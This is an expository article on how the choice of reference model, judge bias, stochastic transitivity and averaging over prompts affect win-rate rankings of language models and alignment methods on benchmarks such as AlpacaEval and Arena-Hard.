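# How the choice of reference model changes win-rate evaluations of aligned language models

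## What does a win rate against a reference model measure?

Researchers use win rates to evaluate language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing essays or giving advice. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. One answer comes from the model being evaluated and the other from a fixed *reference model*, which papers also call the baseline or the anchor. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the evaluated model wins. Researchers can rank any number of models by their win rates against the same reference model.

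Much of the evidence about alignment methods takes this form. An alignment method here is a training procedure that moves a language model towards the answers people prefer. Training usually starts from the SFT checkpoint, a model that has learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) but not yet from preferences. Rafailov and colleagues introduced one widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), in 2023. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and shifts probability from the worse answer to the better. Many variants followed, and people who propose a new one usually use a table of win rates to show that it trains better models than the old ones. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) lists the DPO paper and the papers behind three successors (KTO, SimPO and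 ORPO) among the many that rely on a single fixed opponent.

### One prompt through AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Xuechen Li and colleagues released in 2023, has 805 prompts, including "How did US states get their names?" In the example in the project's documentation, the reference model is GPT-4 Turbo and the model under evaluation is the older GPT-4. Both answers trace the names to Native American and European languages and then go through the origins group by group, but they give different meanings for "Alabama": "thicket clearers" in one and "plant gatherers" in the other. The judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer for its detail, range of examples and bold headings, without mentioning the difference over Alabama.

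The software stores this verdict as a number between 1 (the reference wins) and 2 (the evaluated model wins). Subtracting 1 gives the evaluated model's result on the prompt, here 0. The judge in this example writes out its reasons. The default judge of AlpacaEval 2.0 produces only a single token, and the software reads off how much probability the judge put on each of the two possible verdicts, so a close call might give 0.45 instead of a flat 0. The average over all 805 prompts is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

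$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(z_m, z_b, x)\,]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the evaluated model $m$ and the reference model $b$, and $f$ is the probability that the judge prefers $z_m$.

If the two models swap roles, the win rate becomes winrate(b, m) = 100 − winrate(m, b). Dubois and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 23.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo would score 76.4% against GPT-4. A model scores exactly 50% against itself because AlpacaEval gives each side half a point when the answers are identical.

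A win rate of 50% means that a model is level with the reference on average, but it doesn't show how the wins are distributed across prompts. A model could score 50% by having an even chance of winning on every prompt, or, if half the prompts are about coding, by winning on all of those and losing on the rest.

The score also means little without the name of the opponent. GPT-4's 23.6% looks poor beside the 95.3% it had on the first version of AlpacaEval, where the reference was an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The judge changed between the versions as well, but the stronger opponent must account for most of the drop. (AlpacaEval now reports a length-controlled win rate by default, a regression estimate of the result if both answers were equally long.)

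### How far to trust the judge

A win rate measures one judge's preferences. For the first version of their benchmark, AlpacaEval's developers compared the GPT-4 judge with crowd workers on about 650 prompts, with four human verdicts each. The judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, while a single crowd worker agreed with the other three 65.7% of the time. The judge therefore predicted the majority's verdict at least as well as another worker would have, although the developers add that these workers often put style ahead of factual accuracy.

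Language-model judges also have a position bias, meaning they tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always came first would score 60% against an equally good reference. AlpacaEval picks the order at random for each prompt and uses that order for every model it evaluates. The Arena-Hard benchmark has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, which requires twice as many judgments but means that if the judge picks the first answer both times, the two verdicts cancel.

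Some noise remains even when the answers, judge and settings stay the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the same judge three times with identical settings on fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and the reference model o3-mini, to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between any two runs, the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on about 21% of the prompts. The overall score hardly moved because nearly equal numbers of changes went in each direction. A one-point gap between two alignment methods is therefore no larger than the difference that rerunning the judge can produce.

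### Why use a single reference?

Evaluations use a single reference model to save money. Comparing every pair of M models, in a round robin, takes M(M−1)/2 comparisons per prompt. If one of the M serves as the reference, M−1 are enough. The AlpacaEval leaderboard had more than 120 models by 2024. A round robin of 120 models has 7,140 pairings and would cost up to about $71,000 at the project's upper figure of $10 per run of 805 prompts. The 119 pairings with the reference would cost at most $1,190. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a round robin of 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. They put the single-reference design at 16,500 comparisons (22 × 750), although 21 opponents need only 15,750. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost of either design, and *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and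 colleagues, 2025) points this out for the round robin.

Using one reference model is also convenient, because a new model needs only one run against the reference and the scores already on the leaderboard do not change. The team behind a new alignment method can compare its result with published scores of models it has never run.

Which opponent to choose depends on what the researchers want to know. Four kinds are common in alignment papers:

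| Reference | Question |
|---|---|
| Human-written answers | Does the judge prefer the model's answers to a person's? |
| The SFT checkpoint | How much did preference training add to the starting model? |
| A model trained with an earlier method, such as DPO | Does the new method improve on the old one? |
| A frontier model | How close does the model come to the strongest systems of its day? |

A win rate compares a new alignment method directly with an earlier one only when the reference model was trained with the earlier method. With any other reference, a claim that method A beats method B is inferred from each method's win rate against that reference. Most published rankings of alignment methods on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are inferred this way, because these benchmarks supply a frontier model as the reference.

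### The reference policy is something else

Alignment papers use the word "reference" for a second thing, and the two are easy to confuse. DPO minimises the following loss on each training pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The loss falls as training raises the better answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, more than the worse answer's. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the copy.

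A reference model is the opponent in an evaluation and is distinct from the reference policy, which a model is penalized for moving away from during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning with an objective that included this penalty. They set its weight to zero because it did not improve results, so training no longer used a reference policy. Their evaluation still used o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as reference models. A single network can fill both roles when a paper reports win rates against the SFT checkpoint. Even then, changing the reference model requires only another round of judging, while changing the reference policy requires training the model again.

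### The references of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Arena runs Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In April 2024 it published Arena-Hard v0.1, a set of 500 prompts, most of them technical problems. To build the set, Arena sorted 200,000 prompts from visitors into topics, kept 250 topics with demanding prompts and drew two prompts from each.

*SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a DPO variant, reprints the judge's instructions. The judge must first write its own answer, then check both models' answers against it for mistakes. It returns one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between scores. Finally, Arena converts the result back into a win rate against the reference.

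Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts in coding and mathematics and 250 in creative writing, each set with its own reference model.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 (2023) | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (January 2024) | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (April 2024) | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 |
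| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 |

In AlpacaEval 2.0 the same model is opponent and judge, so GPT-4 Turbo rules on its own answers 805 times per evaluation.

An Arena-Hard "win rate" also departs from the average in the formula above. According to Yorke, the current scoring counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win. The three runs that gave GPT-4.1 mini between 52.8% and 54.0% treated the five verdicts as evenly spaced. An earlier run of the same comparison, which used Arena-Hard's own weights and style adjustment, gave 48.0%, on the other side of 50%.

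Researchers still use both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Liu and colleagues evaluated on Arena-Hard 2.0 in March 2026, *SP^2DPO* used the Arena-Hard judge prompt in January, and Yorke's study of the judge dates from October. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a training paper from September 2025, included AlpacaEval 2.0 in its evaluation, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiments on AlpacaEval 2.0's prompts. These few papers don't show how widely either benchmark is used.

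AlpacaEval's last listed major update was on March 12, 2024, when length control became the default. The leaderboard page shows no date, but new results are added through the project's code repository. The repository last changed on August 9, 2025, according to OpenTrain AI's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a third-party tracker that checked a year later. That change may not have affected the leaderboard, so at the time of the check, the official ranking had not changed since August 2025, and possibly for longer.

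### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how much the ranking of the same models changes when the reference model is swapped. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

Say the first reference gives the order A, B, C, D and the second gives A, C, D, B. Four models make six pairs. The rankings agree on A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D. They disagree on B–C and B–D, because B has dropped from second place to last. Tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed ones give −1. (Rankings with ties need a correction to the denominator, which Gao and colleagues include.)

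Two rankings can have a high tau and still disagree on an important comparison. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so a tau of 0.905 means that the rankings order 11 pairs differently. If one of those pairs is a new alignment method and the method it was meant to improve on, the paper's main result is reversed.

The definition of a win rate does not guarantee that two methods will rank in the same order against every reference model. Suppose method A scores 60% against reference R and method B scores 55%. By symmetry, R scores 40% against A and 45% against B. These scores do not determine how A would do against B, or how either method would do against another reference S. AlpacaEval's developers concede that their checks against human verdicts do not establish "whether win-rates against a reference model is a good evaluation strategy". Anyone using win rates to choose between two alignment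 methods therefore needs to know whether the method that scores higher against R would also score higher against S.

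## When would the ranking be the same whatever the reference model?

A change of reference cannot alter a ranking if one condition holds for every pair of methods: whenever A does at least as well as B against one reference, it does at least as well as B against every other. Write $P(A,R)$ for A's win rate against R, expressed as a probability. The condition is then

$$P(A,R) \ge P(B,R) \iff P(A,S) \ge P(B,S) \qquad \text{for all } A, B, R, S.$$

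Psychologists and economists studied this condition long before anyone ranked language models. In their work, $P(a,b)$ is the chance that a person offered $a$ and $b$ picks $a$. They call the condition *independence* because the order of two options does not depend on which third option both are compared with.

Independence from the reference model is a stronger assumption than the one researchers usually discuss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe that assumption as transitivity, meaning that if A loses to the reference and the reference loses to B, then A loses to B. This applies only when one model loses to the reference and the other beats it, so it doesn't determine the order of two small models that both lose to a frontier reference model.

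### Equivalent forms of the condition

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in "Substitutability and Similarity in Binary Choices" (1969) that independence is equivalent to three other properties. Ryan's "Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities" (2016) restates their theorem with a full proof.

One of these properties is that A scores at least as high as B against any reference R exactly when A wins at least half of its direct comparisons with B. Suppose the order is the same against every reference, and A scores at least as high as B. This also holds when B is the reference. B scores 50% against itself, so A scores at least 50% against B. Conversely, if the head-to-head result determines the order against every reference, then all references give the same order.

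This argument holds only if B is one of the possible references. If the references are all frontier models, they could all produce the same ranking, and that ranking could still differ from the head-to-head result.

Another equivalent property is *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins:

$$P(A,B) \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P(B,C) \ge \tfrac12 \ \implies \ P(A,C) \ge \max\{P(A,B),\, P(B,C)\}.$$

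In Tversky and Russo's version, if A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, $P(A,C)$ must also be strictly larger than both $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$.

A footnote in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) explains why this property determines how two models rank against a third. Suppose A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and C is the reference.

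- If B wins at least half against C, strong stochastic transitivity puts A's score against C at or above B's.
- If B wins less than half against C and A wins at least half, A's score is plainly higher.
- If both win less than half, then C beats A and A is at least level with B. Strong stochastic transitivity then means that C does at least as well against B as against A, so A does at least as well as B against C.

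(Sixty years later Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, called the equivalence apparently well known, could not find a published proof and wrote their own.)

The last equivalent property is a single underlying scale. Each model has one score $u$, and $P(A,R) = F(u(A), u(R))$ for some function $F$ that rises with the first score and falls with the second. In Ryan's proof, each option's score is its win rate against one fixed option, and any option will do. So if independence holds, win rates against a single reference give the correct order, and a round robin can only make the estimates more precise. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that averaging each model's results over all opponents also gives this order.

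Most later authors use "strong stochastic transitivity" for a slightly weaker property, without the strict inequality. Under the weaker version, changing the reference can never reverse the order of two models, but it can make them tie. Ryan gives an example in which two options each win a third of the time against a stronger one, even though one beats the other two-thirds of the time.

The noisy-sorting model in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) is an extreme case in which the better item wins with the same probability, say 70%, however large the gap between the two items. Every language model better than the reference would score 70% and every worse one 30%, so comparing against a single reference would only split the models into two groups.

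### Bradley-Terry scores are sufficient but not necessary

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ranking is the same whatever the reference. The probability that model $A$ beats reference $R$ is $P(A,R) = \sigma(s_A - s_R)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is a model's score. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, a model with a higher score has a higher win rate against every reference. The same holds for any other strictly increasing function, such as the cumulative normal distribution in the Thurstone model.

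The condition does not require such a curve. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars, numbered from best to worst. Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with 5/8, car 1 to car 3 with 7/8, and car 2 to car 4 with certainty. If these probabilities came from differences between scores, the first two would mean that $s_1 - s_2 > s_3 - s_4$. Adding $s_2 - s_3$ to both sides gives $s_1 - s_3 > s_2 - s_4$, so buyers would have to prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as strongly as car 2 to car 4, but the actual probabilities are 7/8 and 1.

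Shah and colleagues explain the pattern with two factors. Buyers always choose a car that goes at least 10 km further per litre, and otherwise they choose by comfort. The cars manage 20, 18, 12 and 6 km per litre, so buyers choose between cars 2 and 4 on fuel economy but between cars 1 and 3 on comfort. The order of the cars is still the same against every opponent, except that cars 1 and 2 tie against car 4 because both always beat it. Changing those two probabilities from 100% to 99% and 98% removes the tie, and the probabilities still don't fit any set of score differences.

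A ranking can be the same whatever the reference model, even when the Bradley-Terry model fits the data poorly. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) rejected the Bradley-Terry model on human votes from Chatbot Arena, but that result alone doesn't show whether the order of the models changes with the opponent.

### The absence of cycles is not enough

Suppose A wins 60% against B and B wins 80% against C. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) distinguishes three levels of transitivity by how often A must then beat C. Weak transitivity requires at least 50%, which is enough to rule out a cycle. Moderate transitivity requires more than 60%, and strong transitivity more than 80%. Only strong transitivity ensures that the ranking stays the same when the reference model changes.

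One of their examples comes from experiments in which female túngara frogs chose between male calls. Call B won 63% of trials against A, A won 84% against C, and B won 69% against C. B beats A and both beat C, so there is no cycle. But with C as the reference, A ranks above B because it has the higher win rate against C.

Two references can also reverse each other. He and Natenzon cite an experiment in which 21 students at Caltech chose between simple lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a high-risk lottery and a low-risk one until each student was about equally likely to pick either. They then set both against two further lotteries, one slightly better than the low-risk lottery and one slightly worse:

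| Reference lottery | High-risk lottery's win rate | Low-risk lottery's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the low-risk one | 22% | 5% |
| Slightly worse than the low-risk one | 67% | 96% |

The low-risk lottery looks much worse against one reference and much better against the other, although the students were indifferent between the two original lotteries. This is because people easily see which of two similar lotteries is better, so they choose it almost every time. When the lotteries are dissimilar, they have to weigh a larger prize against a better chance of winning, and their choices move back towards 50%.

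Tversky and Russo found the same effect when they asked prison inmates to pick the larger of two rectangles. The inmates chose a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over one of a different shape with the same area as the first. The moderate utility model, which Halff proposed in 1976 and He and Natenzon analyse, accounts for this by dividing the difference in value by a distance:

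$$P(i,j) = F\!\left(\frac{u(i)-u(j)}{d(i,j)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is an option's value and $d(i,j)$ measures how different the two options are. If judges of language models behave this way, a model whose answers resemble the reference's will get a more extreme score than an equally good model with a different style. Its score will be too high if the reference is slightly worse and too low if the reference is slightly better.

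Researchers disagree about how often human choices satisfy strong transitivity. Shah and colleagues quote a study of choice experiments which concluded that it "usually survives scrutiny". He and Natenzon quote a review which found frequent violations of strong transitivity but few of the weak and moderate versions. He and Natenzon's own examples all mix similar options with dissimilar ones. Tables of alignment results often mix them too, since several methods may start from one SFT checkpoint while the reference model comes from another company.

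### Averaging over prompts can break the condition

Averaging over prompts can reverse a ranking even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose half the prompts are coding and half are creative writing, and the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly on each type. Method A produces a model that scores 1 on both types. Method B produces a model that scores 3 on coding and −1.5 on writing. A weak reference scores −1 on both types, and a strong one scores 3 on both.

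Against the weak reference, A is 2 points ahead on every prompt and wins $\sigma(2)$ = 88.1% of the time. B is 4 points ahead on coding (98.2%) and half a point behind on writing (37.8%), for an average of 68.0%. Against the strong reference, A is always 2 points behind and wins 11.9% of the time. B is level on coding (50%) and 4.5 points behind on writing (1.1%), for an average of 25.5%. A's win rate is 20 percentage points higher than B's against the weak reference and nearly 14 lower against the strong one.

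| Reference | Scores (coding, writing) | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | (−1, −1) | 88.1% | 68.0% |
| A itself | (1, 1) | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Fairly strong | (2, 2) | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Strong | (3, 3) | 11.9% | 25.5% |

Head to head, A beats B 52.2% of the time. The pairwise winners all fit one order, in which the strong reference beats A, A beats B, and B beats the weak reference. Among references that are equally good at both types, the ranking of A and B flips at a reference score of about 1.13, barely above A's own score. B ranks first against every stronger reference of this kind. A team that checked its result against several of them would get the same ranking each time, even though A beats B head to head.

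The ranking changes because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A already wins most comparisons against the weak reference, so B's 2-point lead on coding raises its win rate only 10 percentage points above A's, while its 2.5-point deficit on writing puts it 50 below. Against the strong reference, A loses most comparisons, so B's win rate is 38 percentage points higher on coding and only 11 lower on writing. The ranking therefore favors steady quality when the reference is weak and occasional excellence when it is strong.

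The reversal does not require two references of different strength. When two models have similar scores on every prompt, the gap between their win rates is approximately

$$P(A,R) - P(B,R) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p_x(1-p_x)\,(s_A(x) - s_B(x))\,\big]$$

where $s_A(x)$ and $s_B(x)$ are their scores on prompt $x$, and $p_x$ is the chance that either of them beats the reference on it. The factor $p_x(1-p_x)$ acts as a weight. It is 0.25 on a prompt where the models are level with the reference, and about 0.05 where they win or lose 95% of the time. Changing the reference therefore changes how much each prompt counts.

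Suppose a new method raises a model's coding score from 0 to 0.5 and lowers its writing score from 0 to −0.4. Against a reference that scores 0 on coding and 3 on writing, the old model wins 27.4% of comparisons and the new one wins 32.7%. If the reference instead scores 3 on coding and 0 on writing, the old model still wins 27.4%, but the new one wins only 23.9%. The new method therefore improves the win rate against the first reference and lowers it against the second, even though the old model does equally well against both.

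Averaging over prompts can't make the ranking of two models reverse with the choice of reference if one model is at least as good as the other on every prompt, because that model does at least as well on each prompt against any reference. Such a reversal is possible only for methods that improve responses to some prompts and worsen responses to others. A typical example would be a method that improves reasoning but makes creative writing somewhat worse.

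### A cycle without an inconsistent judge

Averaging can also produce a full cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in the eighteenth century for elections with three candidates, and it carries over if prompts take the place of voters. Suppose a judge ranks three models on three prompts and always prefers the answer it has ranked higher:

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
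| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Model A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. Each of these win rates is two-thirds, so the averaged preferences form a cycle even though the judge ranks the three models consistently on every prompt.

Any single reference will produce a ranking of these models, but no ranking of them can be correct. When C is the reference, B scores 67%, C 50% and A 33%. The order is C, A, B when A is the reference and A, B, C when B is the reference, so each model comes first once and last once across the three rankings.

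*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, similarly explains that human choices can form cycles because the options have several aspects, and different aspects decide different comparisons. A cycle in overall win rates is therefore weak evidence that a judge is inconsistent. To show inconsistency, researchers have to find cycles among the judge's verdicts on a single prompt.

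### Sources of dependence on the reference

A ranking can change with the reference for several separate reasons:

- The judge may be inconsistent on a single prompt, with the answers held fixed. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people make predictable cycles of choices under certain experimental conditions, and researchers have since reported intransitive verdicts from language-model judges. A judge can also break strong transitivity without any cycle, as the students did with the lotteries.

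- Averaging over unlike prompts can change the order even if the judge is perfect. More prompts of the same kinds don't help, because the true win rates themselves are in a different order against each reference. Reporting results separately for each type of prompt does help, provided that the prompts within a type are alike.

- Sampling noise can make two references disagree when the true order is the same against both. A prompt is informative about two models if their verdicts against the reference differ on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even with the most informative of their 22 references, that takes about 1,012 prompts in total, and Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750.

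- The judge may have a bias tied to the reference's style. A general taste for long answers need not matter here. If length adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, the models still lie on a single scale, though not one of pure quality. The order can change when the bias depends on how an answer compares with the reference's. Suppose a judge marks an answer down whenever it is shorter than its opponent, and that A's answers are slightly better than B's but shorter. Against a very terse reference, neither method pays the penalty and A leads. If the reference's answers are longer than A's and shorter than B's, only A pays it, and B can come out ahead.

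## Do judges' preferences run in circles, and does that move rankings?

A language model that judges three answers to one prompt can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and whether model rankings change with the reference model.

Xu and colleagues took the published AlpacaEval answers of 20 models, whose leaderboard win rates ranged from 5.8% (Vicuna-13B) to 57.5% (Yi-Large-Preview). GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's usual judge, compared every pair of models. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo judged four selected groups of three models. Both judges gave a probability for each comparison instead of just naming a winner. The researchers ran each comparison four times, twice with each answer first, and averaged the results.

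### Conflicting verdicts on single prompts

Their main measure is the percentage of non-transitive cases, meaning the share of prompts on which the three verdicts don't fit any single ranking of the three answers. An average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. With wins, losses and ties, three comparisons can come out in 27 ways, of which 13 fit a ranking and 14 don't. Only two of the 14 are full cycles. The other twelve involve at least one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. (Two of the 14 patterns printed in the paper's appendix do fit a ranking, such as B over A over C. They must be misprints, because similar models would produce that order on many prompts and the reported rates are low.)

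The table gives the results with the tie rule and without it. Without it, only full cycles count.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, ties | GPT-4 Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (all far apart) | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
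| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (all close) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts conflicted most often on the three closest models. When Xu and colleagues looked at every group of three among the 20 models, they again found that conflicts were most common where the gaps on the AlpacaEval leaderboard were smallest.

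Full cycles are rare. GPT-4 Turbo produced between 2 and 23 across the 805 prompts, depending on the group. A judge that chose each winner at random would produce a cycle on a quarter of the prompts, or about 200.

Most of the conflicts in the "ties" columns therefore depend on the tie rule, and some can arise even when the judge is consistent. Suppose a judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly and gives A a 52% win probability against B, and B a 52% win probability against C. A's win probability against C must then be 54%. The tie rule converts these figures into two ties and a win, which counts as a non-transitive case.

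The tie rule also explains most of the difference between the two judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo often picks an answer because of its position, so its verdicts in the two orders cancel and average near 50%. This produces many ties, which lead to many conflicts. Without the tie rule, its conflict rate is lower than GPT-4 Turbo's in two of the four groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, determine its verdicts once the position bias has cancelled. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low rate of cycles doesn't prove good judgment.

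### The softer measure

Counting conflicts treats a near miss like a flat contradiction. If A always beats B and B always beats C, a 49% result for A against C counts the same as 0%. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the *soft non-transitivity deviation*. It predicts each pair's result from the other two pairs with the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\hat P(A,B) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{P(A,C)}{1-P(A,C)} - \ln\frac{P(B,C)}{1-P(B,C)}\right)$$

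The deviation is the distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between the predicted and observed probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. It is zero when the probabilities match. For GPT-4 Turbo, it rose from 0.112 for the models furthest apart to 0.143 for the closest three. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was about 0.26 in all four groups.

These values are hard to interpret because a judge can deviate from Bradley-Terry without contradicting itself. For example, a judge might be 99% sure that A beats B, that B beats C and that A beats C. These verdicts fit a single ranking. But A and B do equally well against C, so Bradley-Terry predicts 50% for A against B, not 99%. This judge's deviation is about 0.13 with natural logarithms, or 0.19 with base 2, which is as large as most of the values for GPT-4 Turbo. On single prompts, where judges are often nearly certain, the measure therefore mixes confidence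 with inconsistency.

### From single prompts to whole models

Cycles on single prompts matter for a leaderboard only if they remain after averaging over prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the overall win rates of the 20 models when they averaged over both response orders.

They then kept only one of the four judgments for each comparison, chosen at random, and found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. To check that chance was not responsible, they repeated the random choice 50 times. The soft deviation, now computed from overall win rates, averaged 0.00054, compared with 0.00040 for the full data. Chance would also produce this increase, since one judgment is noisier than an average of four. The repeats show that averaging both orders makes the win rates more consistent, but not how much of the remaining 0.00040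 is noise.

The overall win rates did depart from the Bradley-Terry model in milder ways. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the model, GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also score 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%.

Rounding determines whether this breaks the condition for a stable ranking. If the 50% was rounded from 50.4%, GPT-4 Turbo narrowly wins head to head and also does better against Claude 3 Opus, so both comparisons give the same order. If it was rounded from 49.6%, GPT-4o wins head to head but ranks lower when Claude 3 Opus is the reference. The four-point gap between their win rates against Claude 3 Opus may also be partly noise. With 805 all-or-nothing verdicts per model, the standard error of that gap is about 2.3 points, although graded verdicts and shared prompts would make it smaller.

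### How much the rankings moved

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, which gave 20 rankings of the same models. Only four models (20%) held the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on about 12 of the 20 positions (61%). They conclude that evaluations with a fixed reference are unreliable and recommend a round robin with Bradley-Terry scores instead.

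Exact position is a strict measure, because a small change can move many models. If four separate pairs of neighbours swap places, eight of the 20 models change position and agreement falls to 60%. The two rankings still put 186 of the 190 pairs in the same order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.96. If the last model moves to the top, all 20 models change position, but tau is still 0.80. The 61% figure could therefore reflect a few swaps between neighbours or a more serious change in order. Xu and colleagues don't report the tau between the rankings, which would help distinguish the two.

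They also don't separate this instability from sampling noise. The 20 models' AlpacaEval win rates span 51.7 percentage points, so adjacent models are 2.7 points apart on average. Some are much closer, such as Qwen1.5-72B at 26.5% and Claude 3 Sonnet at 25.6%. A win rate of 25% on 805 all-or-nothing verdicts has a standard error of 1.5 points, so some adjacent models would probably swap places on a fresh set of prompts even with the same reference. The 20 rankings share their prompts, which cancels part of this noise, but each uses a different reference's answers. They don't compare two rankings made with the same reference on separate halves of the prompts. If those also agreed on only about 61% of positions, the choice of reference would explain little.

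Cycles on single prompts are too rare to explain large changes in rank. Reversing one verdict on each of the 23 prompts with a full cycle would remove every cycle among the three closest models. Even if all 23 reversals affected the same pair, that pair's win rate would move by less than three points, which could swap close neighbours but not move a model far up or down the table. The order can also change without any cycles, either because win rates average over unlike prompts or because the reference is so weak or strong that its results barely distinguish the models.

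### Does removing the cycles change the ranking?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested this directly on a small scale. Four language models acted as judges, comparing every pair of summaries that eight summarization systems had written for each of 30 documents. The researchers then used an algorithm that reverses the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, and compared the resulting ranking of the eight systems with one from human ratings.

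On coherence, one of four qualities judged, the repair raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama 3.1 70B, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o mini, and left it unchanged for the other two judges. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so each change amounts to one pair switching order. This experiment compared every system with every other, so the result doesn't show how cycles would affect a ranking based on a single reference, which uses far fewer comparisons.

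Between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle on coherence, depending on the judge. Gupta and Kumar stress that across the four qualities, 33 to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Even rare cycles can affect this many documents, because each document has 56 groups of three. If 0.8% of groups form cycles at random, about 36% of documents will contain one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 0.8% of groups formed cycles on coherence, and 33% of documents contained one.

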